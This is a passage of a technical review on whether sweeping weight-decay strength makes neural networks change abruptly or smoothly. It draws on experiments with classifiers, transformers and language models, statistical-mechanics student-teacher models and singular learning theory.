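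Ersoy and Wiesner then replaced the L2 penalty with one that pushed a two-number summary inside the network towards random noise. The error again rose in stages, first to an intermediate level and then to that of a trivial network. So the stages seem to come from the data and the error, and a penalty on the weights is only one way to reveal them. The penalty may still affect how abruptly a network moves between stages. The way the sweep is run also affects this. When Ersoy and Wiesner trained a new network at each β, some networks near the transition became accurate and others trivial at the same β.

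### Losing an ability or replacing a mechanism

When the digit classifier stops recognizing a digit, its training error rises and its accuracy falls. But when a network replaces one mechanism with another, such as a lookup table with a circular calculation, it still gives right answers, so the change can't be detected from its accuracy.

An L2 penalty more readily makes a network drop an ability than replace one method with another. Dropping a digit raises the error a lot, so the solutions with and without it can have equal total loss (error plus penalty) at a substantial β. Two methods that fit the training data equally well have equal total loss near β = 0, unless their errors diverge as the penalty shrinks their weights.

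The two kinds of change can also happen together. After losing one digit, the classifier might use the freed units to recognize the remaining nine differently, and accuracy for each digit would not show it. One could test this directly by recording the hidden layers' values on images of the remaining digits, just before and just after a jump, and fitting a linear map from the first set of values to the second. If the map fits as well as one fitted between two neighbouring networks with no jump between them, the classifier has lost a digit and otherwise works as before.

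Some transformers do replace one method with another. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) studied tasks that require combining simple rules. Some networks memorized input-output pairs, while others learned the rules and could apply them to new combinations. Larger weight decay and smaller starting weights both favoured learning the rules.

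*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) found that the timing of regularization also matters. On a similar task, whether a network memorized or reasoned was decided in a short window of training, and weight decay outside that window had essentially no effect. This held even when the total regularization over the run was fixed. Two networks could therefore finish with the same β and the same training error but different mechanisms, because β was high at different times. Small starting weights also made the reasoning solution harder to reach in limited training time, which partly contradicts the advice to start from small weights. The window is sharp in training time, which does not imply a sharp threshold in β.

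Which layers the penalty acts on can matter as much as its strength. Transformers can learn in context, using examples in their input to work out an answer, or they can rely on associations stored in their weights during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) found that without weight decay, in-context learning appeared and then faded as stored associations took over. Weight decay on the feedforward layers, which hold most of the stored associations, helped in-context learning persist, but weight decay on the attention layers alone did not. Above an L2 strength of about 0.0001, in-context learning became temporary again, and the model also stored associations poorly. As β increases, in-context learning can therefore change from temporary to persistent and back to temporary.

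In the simplified model in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), unlike in the transformer experiments, in-context learning fades only with some penalty, however small, on the attention part. The proposed cause of fading in the transformer experiments is competition between two circuits, whereas in the model the penalty must weaken one of them. In both cases, a penalty on one part of a network can determine which of two working methods it keeps. A sweep of a single β for all weights mixes these effects.

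### A threshold in the network or in the tool

*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* trained 64 small vision transformers (transformers that process images) on pictures of traffic signs and examined them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network. It learns to rewrite another network's internal values as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature means something to a person. Of the training settings varied, weight decay had the largest effect on how the autoencoders behaved. The paper reports a sharp threshold near a weight decay of 0.01 in a sweep that matched the other settings. The autoencoders kept using the same few features below that threshold and used a diverse set above it.

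The paper attributes the change to the geometry of the networks' representations, but a gradual change in a network could also cause an abrupt change in the autoencoder. If the network's internal values slowly spread over more directions as weight decay rises, the autoencoder might keep relying on a few features until those no longer reconstruct the values well enough, then abruptly start using many.

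Other work on sparse autoencoders gives mixed evidence about whether the network itself changed. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 sparse autoencoders on five larger vision transformers and found that the underlying network accounted for most of the variation in the autoencoders' quality, which supports a change in the network. But *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that the learned features can differ substantially between random seeds and training choices, and that an L2 penalty on the autoencoder's own weights makes them more consistent on MNIST. Neither result shows whether the change near 0.01 was sharp inside the transformers.

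Researchers could determine whether the threshold comes from the networks or the autoencoders by measuring the same networks without an autoencoder. For instance, they could plot how the variation in the networks' internal values spreads over independent directions as weight decay rises. They could also retrain the autoencoders with other seeds and sparsity settings. If the threshold moves when these change, it is at least partly an artifact of the autoencoders.

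Limited training time could also produce such a threshold. With a learning rate of 0.001, for example, a weight decay of 0.01 takes about 100,000 steps to shrink an unused weight to roughly a third of its size, and a weaker decay takes longer.

### A threshold in curvature

Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found a threshold in one type of network and none in another. They studied sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. On a parabola with curvature S, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. If S exceeds 2/η, the distance grows and gradient descent cannot settle. In practice, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there.

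They trained fully connected networks with 200 hidden units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using the whole training set at every step. Their sweep had 20 runs, with β from 0.000005 to 0.015. (These values are half the paper's, because its penalty includes a factor of one half.) The learning rate η was 0.02, so sharpness should have settled near 2/η = 100. It did for small β, but above a critical β it settled at lower values as β increased, and was about 80 at β = 0.01. Six random seeds at that β gave consistent results. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, sharpness still reached 2/η, and weight decay only damped the oscillations around it.

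Their explanation compares two forces on the sharpness. Leaving out a small correction, sharpness grows at each step by about

η × (α − 2βc)

Here α is the rise in sharpness from fitting the data, and c measures how fast sharpness falls when all the weights shrink together. If 2βc exceeds α early enough, sharpness stops rising before it reaches 2/η. In the fully connected networks, c exceeded α/(2β) when weight decay was high. In the convolutional networks, c stayed below this value throughout the rise in sharpness, at every weight decay tested. Saether and colleagues leave open why the two architectures differ.

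They call the change a phase transition, but the sharpness bends away from its old value without jumping. In the terms used for β sweeps, this looks like a corner at most. They ran the sweep at only one network size, and above β = 0.0125 the networks took too long to reach a steady sharpness. The threshold is a feature of the training dynamics and depends on the learning rate. Crossing it did not harm performance on new images, and the experiment does not show that the networks began to classify them by a different method. It does show that a threshold found in one architecture may be absent from another, even on the same images.

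### Sweeps that look smooth

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, measured circuits directly but varied a different setting. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task and counted its connections.

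Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. One circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. The paper also compared models of the same total size at five sparsity levels, from 14.8 million nonzero weights down to 0.9 million. Sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. The paper reports no jump in this trade-off.

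That is only weak evidence of smooth change. Each level has about half as many weights as the one before, so an abrupt switch could occur between two levels. The circuit sizes are averages over 20 tasks, so they could change gradually even if each task switched abruptly at its own sparsity. Circuit size may also change while the algorithm stays the same, or stay the same while the algorithm changes. Gao and colleagues trained models at three ordinary weight decays (0.03, 0.1 and 0.3), but plotted only the loss for those models.

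A penalty can also cause a jump where a fixed limit would not. As the penalty on the linear network with three weight matrices increases, the network's overall weight jumps from half the signal to zero, skipping the values in between. If one instead capped the network's sum of squared weights and slowly lowered the cap, the overall weight would pass through all of those values. A smooth sweep of a limit therefore does not imply that a sweep of β will be smooth, even on the same task.

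*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) varies weight decay in a toy network that has more features to store than dimensions. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it causes some interference between the features. The network represented nearly all the features when weight decay was small, but only about as many as it had dimensions when weight decay was large. The share of features represented changed smoothly in between, for several distributions of how often each feature occurs.

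This is a counterexample to the idea that weight decay always switches a network's overall strategy at one value. But the share includes only features whose weights exceed a fixed size, so it would still fall smoothly if a thousand features each vanished abruptly at a slightly different β. Plotting each feature separately would distinguish a gradual change from many small jumps.

### Language models

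Few studies sweep β in language models and then examine the models' internals. In the most useful one, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families, with up to 4 billion weights, and varied AdamW's weight decay around the usual default of 0.1. They mainly studied how well the models learned new tasks afterwards, but they also made three kinds of internal measurement.

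The first used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal values. Probes for a text's sentiment and topic tended to become more accurate as weight decay rose, at every layer and in all five set-ups, with small reversals and no reported threshold. The gap between loss on training text and loss on new text also shrank steadily in the OLMo-2 models where it was measured.

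They then measured the rank of two products of attention matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions each product uses. The first product determines which earlier words the model attends to, and its rank fell gradually, to about half at a weight decay of 1.0. The second determines what information the model copies from those words. In the Llama-2 models, its rank stayed almost constant up to a weight decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, and performance dropped with it.

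An L2 penalty on two multiplied matrices affects their product as it would in a linear network with one hidden layer, where directions fade out smoothly, one after another, as the penalty grows. AdamW does not minimize an L2-penalized loss, so this theory is only a guide, but the gradual decline in the first product fits it. The collapse in the second product might be many directions fading at nearly the same weight decay, a failure of training at extreme settings, or a real jump. Because performance fell at the same time, the collapse looks more like the loss of an ability than the replacement of one method by another.

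Han and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same loss can differ in how well they learn new tasks. They trained an OLMo-2 model on 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the usual amount, once with weight decay of 0.1 and once with 0.3. Loss on new text was 2.609 at 0.1 and 2.621 at 0.3, yet the model trained at 0.3 did noticeably better after further training on new tasks. The two models must have differed internally, but the measurements do not identify a circuit that changed.

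Penalties on other properties give similar results. *Representation Geometry Mediates Neural Circuit Formation* varied the strength of a penalty that keeps a network from stretching some directions far more than others. Over 27 runs, the unevenness of the stretching changed systematically with the penalty's strength, while the time to grok stayed fairly stable. In a small language model with 29 million weights, the penalty roughly halved the unevenness, from 96 to 49.

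None of these experiments tracks a known circuit across closely spaced values of β. For a language model, one could choose a simple task whose circuit is already understood, train perhaps 20 small models with weight decays between 0.1 and 2, and test the circuit in each by removing its parts. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would show how much circuits differ at the same β, and so whether a difference between neighbouring models could be due to the seed alone.

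## Noise, data and weight decay in statistical mechanics models

Most sweeps of β hold the amount of training data and the noise in training fixed. In simple networks that physicists have solved since the 1990s, both help determine whether the network changes abruptly as β rises. The same transition between two states can be smooth with little data and abrupt with more.

### Student and teacher

These models use two networks, a teacher with fixed weights that labels random inputs and a student that learns from the labelled examples. In the simplest case each network is a single unit, which multiplies N inputs by N weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a sigmoid. However large N is, the student's average error on new inputs depends on only two numbers, called overlaps. Q is the average of the student's squared weights, so it measures their size, and R is the average product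 of each student weight with the matching teacher weight. If the teacher's squared weights average 1, R/√Q is the cosine of the angle between the student's and teacher's weight vectors, and a perfect student has Q = R = 1.

In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) treated training as a noisy process. After long enough training, the probability of any setting of the weights is proportional to e^(−energy/T). The energy is the training error summed over all examples, plus any penalty on the weights. The temperature T sets the strength of the noise.

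A setting with low energy is more probable than one with high energy, but there may be vastly more settings with high energy. The free energy takes both facts into account:

free energy = energy / T − entropy

The entropy is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that share the same Q and R. The most probable values of Q and R minimize the free energy.

If F is the free energy per weight, the probability of a pair (Q, R) is roughly proportional to e^(−NF). For any finite N, the average of Q or R is a ratio of integrals that vary smoothly with β, T and the number of examples, so it is smooth too. The average can jump only in the limit of infinite N, where all the probability collects at the lowest value of F. It then jumps when one minimum drops below another. Seung and colleagues also showed that the number of examples P generally has to grow in proportion to N for the error to keep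 falling, so theorists measure data in examples per weight.

### A jump that stronger weight decay removes

In 1999, Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser, in *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, let the student's weights grow to any length and added an L2 penalty to the energy. They worked in the high-temperature limit, where the noise is very strong and the number of examples correspondingly large. The quirks of individual examples then average out, and the training error equals the error on new inputs. Two combined settings remain, the scaled amount of data a = P/(NT) and the scaled weight decay b = β/T. (The error here is a sum over examples, so β is P times as large as it would be next to an average.) For a single unit, the free energy per weight is

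F = a × error + b × Q − ½ ln(Q − R²)

error = 1/6 + (1/π) arcsin(Q/(1 + Q)) − (2/π) arcsin(R/√(2(1 + Q)))

The last term of F is the entropy. It increases with Q − R², which measures the part of the student's weights unrelated to the teacher, because there are more ways to arrange this part when it is larger. Without a penalty, the weights grow indefinitely, because the error of a sigmoid unit has an upper limit and the entropy has none. With a penalty but no data, Q settles at 1/(2b), which is 500 at b = 0.001.

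Ahr and colleagues held b at 0.001 and increased the data. A second minimum with short weights appears at a = 12 and becomes the better one at about 15, and the old minimum with long weights disappears at about 21.6. Solving their equations at a = 15, just before the switch, gives these two states:

| | Long weights | Short weights |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 327 | 2.7 |
| R | 17.1 | 1.5 |
| Cosine of the angle to the teacher | 0.95 | 0.93 |
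| Error | 0.176 | 0.047 |
| a × error | 2.64 | 0.70 |
| b × Q | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| Minus the entropy | −1.77 | 0.51 |
| F | 1.20 | 1.22 |

The student with the longer weight vector has nearly four times the other's error, although the direction of its vector is slightly closer to the teacher's. Its weights are so large that the sigmoid is almost always saturated, so it outputs nearly −1 or 1 where the teacher gives something in between. The jump is therefore a change in the scale of the weights, and both students use the same method.

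The difference in F is only 0.015, but its effect on the probabilities grows with the size of the network. With 100 weights, the long state is only about four times as probable as the short one, while with 10,000 weights it is more than 10⁶³ times as probable.

The jump disappears once b reaches about 0.006. Ahr and colleagues varied the data, but the same equations describe a sweep of β with the data and temperature held fixed. The next table gives Q in the best state for two amounts of data.

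| Scaled weight decay b | Q at a = 10 | Q at a = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 394 | 327 |
| 0.0011 | 353 | 2.7 |
| 0.003 | 102 | 2.6 |
| 0.006 | 34 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

With the larger amount of data, Q drops more than a hundredfold between the first two rows, but with the smaller amount it covers nearly the same range without a jump.

Water behaves in the same way. It boils abruptly at normal pressure, but as the pressure rises, the boiling temperature increases and the densities of liquid and vapour get closer. They become equal at the critical point, about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres, where the boiling line ends. One can therefore turn liquid into vapour without boiling it by raising the pressure, heating the water past the critical temperature and then lowering the pressure again. In the single-unit model, the line of jumps ends near a = 11 and b = 0.006, and a student can likewise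 avoid the jump by going around that end.

So a smooth change with β at one dataset size does not rule out a jump at another. A jump also does not show that the two states differ in kind, since a gradual path may connect them.

### Noisy labels and sacrificed examples

The jump in the single-unit model depends on noise in training, because entropy makes the weight vector long. Noise in the labels can have a similar effect when training has none. *The Cavity Approach to Noisy Learning in Nonlinear Perceptrons* (Luo and Wong, 2001) studies a single sigmoid unit that exactly minimizes its error plus penalty. The teacher adds random noise to its weighted sum before applying the sigmoid. The paper calls the size of this noise the temperature, and at temperature 1 the noise is as large as the signal.

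At temperature 1, the critical amount of data is 1.65 examples per weight. With less data, the error on new examples varies smoothly with β and is lowest near β = 0.05. With more data, two states are locally stable over a range of β, and as β rises the best solution jumps from large weights and poor generalization to small weights and good generalization. Here too, the line of jumps ends at a critical point, and the error changes continuously along a path around that point.

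Luo and Wong used the cavity method, which compares a network trained on all the examples with one that has never seen a particular example. Let t be the weighted sum that the example would produce in the second network and x the sum it produces in the first. Adding the example raises the energy by

½ × (remaining error on the example)² + (x − t)² / (2γ)

The second term penalizes disturbing the fit to all the other examples, and γ measures how easily the network can adjust. If γ is small, every example pulls the network a little towards its label. If γ is large, two very different values of x can be equally good, one that fits the example and one that does not. The student then fits some examples and leaves others wrong.

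With enough data, the student in the long-weight state fits some examples poorly in order to fit the others, while in the short-weight state it treats them all alike. The jump between these states therefore changes how the student handles conflicting evidence as well as the size of its weights. The algorithm doesn't change, though, because a single unit can only compute a sigmoid of a weighted sum.

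In simulations, Luo and Wong saw hysteresis when they swept β at temperature 5 with four examples per weight, along with an intermediate state that the theory does not predict. The predicted positions of the jumps were less reliable. With β at 0.001, the simulated network jumped at 4.84 examples per weight when they added data and at 4.29 when they removed it. The true crossing should lie between the two jumps, but the theory puts it at 5.95. Luo and Wong attribute the mismatch to the small size of the simulated networks and to the many extra local minima that the theory ignores.

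### When hidden units divide the work

A student with several hidden units can specialize, which a single unit cannot do. Suppose the teacher and student each have K hidden units, and the teacher's units have unrelated weights. With few examples, every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally, but with enough examples, each student unit matches a different teacher unit. The order parameter is a student unit's overlap with the teacher unit it matches minus its overlap with the others. Specialization alters what the parts of the network do, so it comes closer to a change of mechanism than a change in the length of the weights does.

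Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, found that sigmoid networks with K hidden units specialize through a second-order transition when K = 2 and a first-order one when K is 3 or more. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, compared sigmoid units with ReLU units. They held the length of the weights fixed and varied the scaled amount of data, P/(NKT).

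| Units | K | Data at which specialization becomes best | Type of transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 2 | 23.7 | Second-order |
| Sigmoid | 5 | 46.6 | First-order |
| Sigmoid | Very large | 69.1 | First-order |
| ReLU | 2 | 6.1 | Second-order |
| ReLU | 10 | 6.2 | Second-order |
| ReLU | Very large | 6.3 (2π) | Second-order |

The orders of the transitions can be compared between sigmoid and ReLU units, but the thresholds can't, because they depend on how one scales the units' outputs. With five sigmoid units, the unspecialized state remains locally stable up to 62.8, well past the switch, so a student can stay stuck in it. In the ReLU network, two specialized states replace the unspecialized one at the threshold, and they generalize almost equally well. In the second state, each student unit points away from its teacher unit. Because ReLU(x) = ReLU(−x) + x, such a unit can still reproduce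 its teacher unit's output if the other units together supply the missing x.

Both results hold beyond high temperatures. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, found a first-order transition for very large K at any training temperature with sigmoid-type units. For ReLU, Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, found a continuous transition at a critical number of examples per weight of

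2πT + (π − 2)/2

This falls to about 0.57 as the noise disappears. In *Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis*, Richert, Straat and colleagues (2023) found only continuous transitions for GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

Unlike the boiling line, the boundary between the unspecialized and specialized phases has no endpoint that a network could go around. The order parameter is exactly zero throughout the unspecialized phase, so it can't become nonzero without at least a corner in its curve. The units, the data and the noise can change the order of this transition, but they can't make it perfectly smooth in an infinitely large network.

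Weight length and specialization can change at different data levels in the same network. Ahr and colleagues let the weights vary in length in a sigmoid network with very large K and a scaled weight decay of 0.0001. The best state went from long to short weights at a data level of about 22 and specialized only at about 88. Someone who saw only the first jump in the error might mistake it for specialization.

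### Grokking, one neuron at a time

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, applied this kind of theory to feature learning, in which a network's hidden neurons adapt to the task. They treat grokking as a change in the fully trained network as the data, noise or width varies, rather than as an event during training. Their order parameter describes a single hidden neuron. In their first model, where the teacher's output is a cubic function of one weighted sum, this parameter is the neuron's overlap with the teacher's weights.

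Before the transition, every neuron's overlap scatters around zero. At the transition, a second minimum of the free energy, with an overlap near 1 or −1, becomes as low as the one near zero. Only enough neurons move there to keep the two minima equal, because moving neurons reduces the network's error, which weakens the pull toward the second minimum. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour in a shrinking container, where the first droplets relieve the pressure, so liquid and vapour coexist over a range of volumes.

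In their second model, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons performs addition modulo 401. As the variance of the training noise falls from 0.227 to 0.175, neurons move to the new state and the unlearned share of the target falls from 100 to about 70 percent. Each neuron switches abruptly, but the network's average output changes continuously, with corners at both ends of this range. A sweep that records only accuracy or total error could miss these switches, so it would help to plot a histogram of the neurons as well. Two separate clusters, with the share of neurons in each changing over the sweep, would be evidence of this mixed state.

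For the cubic teacher, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each size, starting with 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. The transition near a noise variance of 0.18 sharpened as they scaled up all three together. The evidence for modular addition is weaker because they solved the theory's equations numerically instead of training networks, added an unusual sixth-power penalty to make the equations tractable, and assumed that training covers every possible question. With no held-out questions, that model cannot show the gap between memorizing and generalizing that defines grokking in experiments.

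The results also don't isolate the effect of β, because Rubin and colleagues lower the weight decay in proportion whenever they lower the noise. Their setup fixes the spread that the hidden neurons' weights would have without data, which equals the noise variance divided by the weight decay.

### Attention

Two papers from 2026 extend these methods to attention. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous symbol in a sequence. With ordinary softmax attention, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1, the best solution jumped at about 300 training sequences from spreading attention evenly to copying. With linear attention, which uses the scores directly, the layer first began attending to all positions through a second-order transition and then shifted gradually towards copying.

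With softmax attention, the free energy has two separate minima near the threshold, one for even attention and one for copying, and the layer jumps to copying when the copying minimum becomes the lower one. With linear attention, the free energy stays the same if the whole attention pattern changes sign. The layer breaks this symmetry when it begins attending, and Lavie and colleagues argue that the later shift towards copying is gradual because no symmetry is left to break.

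Lavie and colleagues varied the amount of data, but the threshold in their formula also depends on weight decay. Stronger decay on the attention weights raises the amount of data needed for copying. Sweeping β at a fixed amount of data should therefore cross the same threshold and make copying disappear abruptly. Networks trained with Adam closely matched the predicted states. All the softmax runs reached the best solution, but for linear attention the paper reports only the runs that reached it.

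*Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) includes the L2 penalty in its phase diagram. The model has several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism, and must find the one informative token in a sequence. In one version, part of the signal has a constant sign and the sign of the other part flips at random. Two identical heads can use the constant part, but to use the flipping part, each head must respond to a different sign.

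Above a certain β, the heads stay identical until the data reach a threshold, then separate continuously in a second-order transition. For large β, the threshold is proportional to β. Below that certain β, a third phase appears between the other two. Here the heads differ only because they fit different random fluctuations in the training set, and neither has found the flipping signal. This phase delays specialization, so at low β the amount of data needed for specialization rises again as β falls. For some amounts of data, raising β should therefore first make the heads specialize and then make them identical again. Checking only whether the heads differ would miss the first change.

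Catteau and colleagues trained the model from random starting weights, with inputs of up to 6,000 dimensions, and the results agreed with the theory. They also trained small BERT language models on datasets of different sizes and found that attention heads matching grammatical relations emerged sharply as the data grew. They used only one model size in that experiment and did not vary β, so the results don't establish whether the change was a transition or a steep crossover.

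### From infinite models to trained networks

The trained attention models are the best evidence that such predictions can hold for finite networks and ordinary optimizers, but their tasks were built to match the theory, with random inputs and a known right answer. For other networks, the theory's two simplifying assumptions about noise matter more than its assumption of infinite size.

The first is thermal equilibrium, which requires training to run until the result no longer depends on the starting weights. Even Oostwal and colleagues, who simulated networks with only 50 inputs and four hidden units, found this impractical. They started each run slightly biased towards one of the competing states and measured where it settled. In simulations with 100 weights, Ahr and colleagues found that the starting length determined which of the two states the student stayed in, just as starting weights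 can determine the outcome of gradient descent.

The second is the high-temperature limit, which makes the training error equal to the error on new inputs and so rules out memorization. The poorly generalizing student of Ahr and colleagues also fits its training data poorly, so its jump is a bad model for a network that goes from a lookup table to a general calculation. Gradient descent on the whole training set has no noise, which removes the entropy that lengthened the weights. The study by Luo and Wong is closer to that case, and it still has both the jump and the critical point.

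Repeating a sweep of β at several dataset sizes would test whether a jump disappears at some size. If it shrinks and then disappears as the data decrease, the two states are probably connected like liquid and vapour. If a boundary remains at every size and only its sharpness changes, a more likely cause is a symmetry, such as the interchangeability of hidden units.

The form of the penalty also matters. Most software adds β times the sum of squared weights to an average error, so adding examples at a fixed β strengthens both the data and the penalty relative to the noise. In the single-unit model, the student then undergoes the jump only if β × N is below about 0.0005. At larger values, it passes around the critical point, and its weights shrink smoothly as the data grow.

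## Jumps between solutions in singular learning theory

In the statistical mechanics models, a jump requires an infinitely large network. Singular learning theory keeps the network at a fixed size and lets the number of training examples n grow instead. It also accounts exactly for the entropy of a network whose weights are partly redundant. Because of this entropy, a solution that fits slightly worse can be more probable if enough weight settings produce it.

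### Many weight settings, one function

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different predictions. Ridge regression with one weight is identifiable, but neural networks are not. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU neuron by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so a curve of weight settings computes the same function. A network with more neurons than it needs has even more freedom, because if a spare neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

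Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews his theory of such models, which he calls singular. He says that almost all models that extract hidden structure are singular. In classical statistics, the posterior narrows to a bell shape around one best setting as the data grow, and the number of parameters measures a model's complexity. In a singular model, the best settings form curves and surfaces, which can cross each other. No bell shape fits the posterior near a crossing, and counting parameters overstates the complexity.

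### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the definition of "good" gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the lowest loss there. For small ε,

V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1)

Here log is the natural logarithm and m is a whole number. When m = 1, the second factor disappears.

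*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) gives two examples with two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the good settings fill a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² × w₂⁴, they fill a cross along the two axes, and λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 10,000 but the cross's area by a factor of only 10. λ can also be read as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time ε is halved.

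If the loss is shaped like an ordinary bowl in d parameters, λ is d/2. If the best settings form a smooth surface and the loss rises like a bowl away from it, λ is half the number of independent directions that lead off the surface.

### The local free energy

The Bayesian posterior gives each weight setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−n × loss). The loss is the average over the n examples of −log(probability the network gives the right answer). A solution's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the settings around it.

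Settings whose loss exceeds the lowest value L by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because the exponential suppresses them. The remaining settings have a volume of about V(1/n), which shrinks as n^(−λ). The probability of the region is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the local free energy, for which Watanabe derived the formula

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

The term c contains everything that grows more slowly than log n, including the effect of a fixed prior. The solution with the lowest F is the most probable.

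Because n grows much faster than log n, the loss matters more relative to λ as the amount of data increases. If one solution has a lower λ and another has a lower loss, the simpler solution is favoured at first and the more accurate one takes over as n grows. Ignoring constants, the switch happens where n × (difference in loss) equals (difference in λ) × log n. The free-energy curves of the two solutions cross at this point, just as the total-loss curves of two solutions cross in a sweep of β.

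### A pentagon and a hexagon

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on their network that stores six features in two dimensions. In each example, one feature is active with a strength between 0 and 1. The network turns the six inputs into two numbers and computes a reconstruction of the inputs from them. Each feature has two weights, which form an arrow in the plane, and one bias, for a total of 18 parameters.

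In the hexagon solution, six arrows of equal length point in evenly spaced directions. In the pentagon solution, only five features have such arrows, and the output for the sixth is always zero. A variant of the pentagon has a bias of 1/12 for the sixth feature, so its output for that feature is always 1/12, a slightly better guess than zero.

For both solutions, λ is half the number of directions that raise the loss. Rotating the whole hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, but the other 17 directions raise it, so λ is 17/2. The pentagon has three more free directions, because the sixth bias can take any negative value and the sixth arrow can move a little in either dimension while the output stays at zero. That leaves 14 directions that raise the loss, so λ is 7.

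| Solution | λ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The squared errors have to be halved before they go into the formula, because Chen and colleagues define the probability of an example as proportional to e^(−½ × squared error) and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss difference between the pentagon and the hexagon is therefore 0.0103, half the 0.0206 difference in squared error. Halving it more than doubles the predicted crossing, as the next table shows. The last column includes the prior, a bell curve with variance 1 that favours small weights and so adds 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy relative to the pentagon's.

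| Losses used | Crossing without constants | Crossing with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors as listed | n = 445 | n = 601 |
| Halved, as the likelihood requires | n = 1,010 | n = 1,317 |

Chen and colleagues observed the crossing at 600 to 700 examples. They sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each n, using a random walk designed to visit weight settings in proportion to their probability. Their prediction, which uses the errors without halving them, is 601 and looks like a good match. With the likelihood they state, the prediction is about twice the observed value, and they don't explain the difference.

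Their sampling code may have left out the factor of ½, or the constants may be wrong. The constant c depends on the curvature of the loss as well as the prior. A direction with a curvature of 0.2, for example, contributes ½ log 0.2, or −0.8. To put the halved crossing at 650, the constants together would have to favour the hexagon by about 3, instead of favouring the pentagon by 2.75. Random variation between datasets is a less likely explanation. A rough calculation from the two polygons' errors suggests that the crossing varies by about 250 examples from one dataset to another, so an average over ten datasets would vary by about 80.

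The experiment is still good evidence that the posterior switches from the simpler solution to the more accurate one. The close numerical agreement is much weaker evidence for the formula, because it depends on the missing ½ and on constants that nobody has fully calculated.

### From sample size to regularization strength

For transitions driven by hyperparameters, Chen and colleagues refer readers to Watanabe's 2018 textbook and Liam Carroll's 2021 master's thesis. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll reports finding both first- and second-order transitions in the posterior of small ReLU networks. He produced them by varying the true distribution, the rule that generates the data. A sweep of β keeps that rule fixed and changes either the prior or the loss, depending on how the penalty scales with n.

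A fixed prior with variance 1 adds half the sum of squared weights to the free energy, however many examples there are. When the training error is averaged over n examples, this is equivalent to β = 1/(2n), which is 0.0005 for 1,000 examples and 0.000005 for 100,000. The prior changes only the constant c, so it can move a crossing, as in the table above, but its influence shrinks as the number of examples grows.

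If β instead stays fixed as the data grow, as in most software, n multiplies both the average error E and the penalty on the sum of squares N:

F ≈ n × (E + βN) + λ log n + c

The volume law holds for any analytic function (one that a power series describes near every point), so λ is well defined for an analytic error plus penalty too. Let solution 1 be accurate with large weights and solution 2 cruder with smaller ones. If we leave out the constants, their free energies are equal at

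β*(n) = [E₂ − E₁ − (λ₁ − λ₂) × (log n)/n] / (N₁ − N₂)

This boundary follows directly from the free energy formula, though neither Watanabe's review nor Chen and colleagues derive it. As n grows, the correction vanishes and β* approaches the value where the two total losses are equal. E, N and λ are values for the penalized loss near the boundary.

The table uses the made-up solutions from earlier, which differ by 0.30 in error and by 30 in the sum of squares. It also uses a made-up difference of 10 in λ. The last column gives the range of β over which the probability of solution 2 rises from 10 to 90 percent.

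| n | β*(n) | Width of the switch in β |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None above zero | – |
| 1,000 | 0.0077 | 0.00015 |
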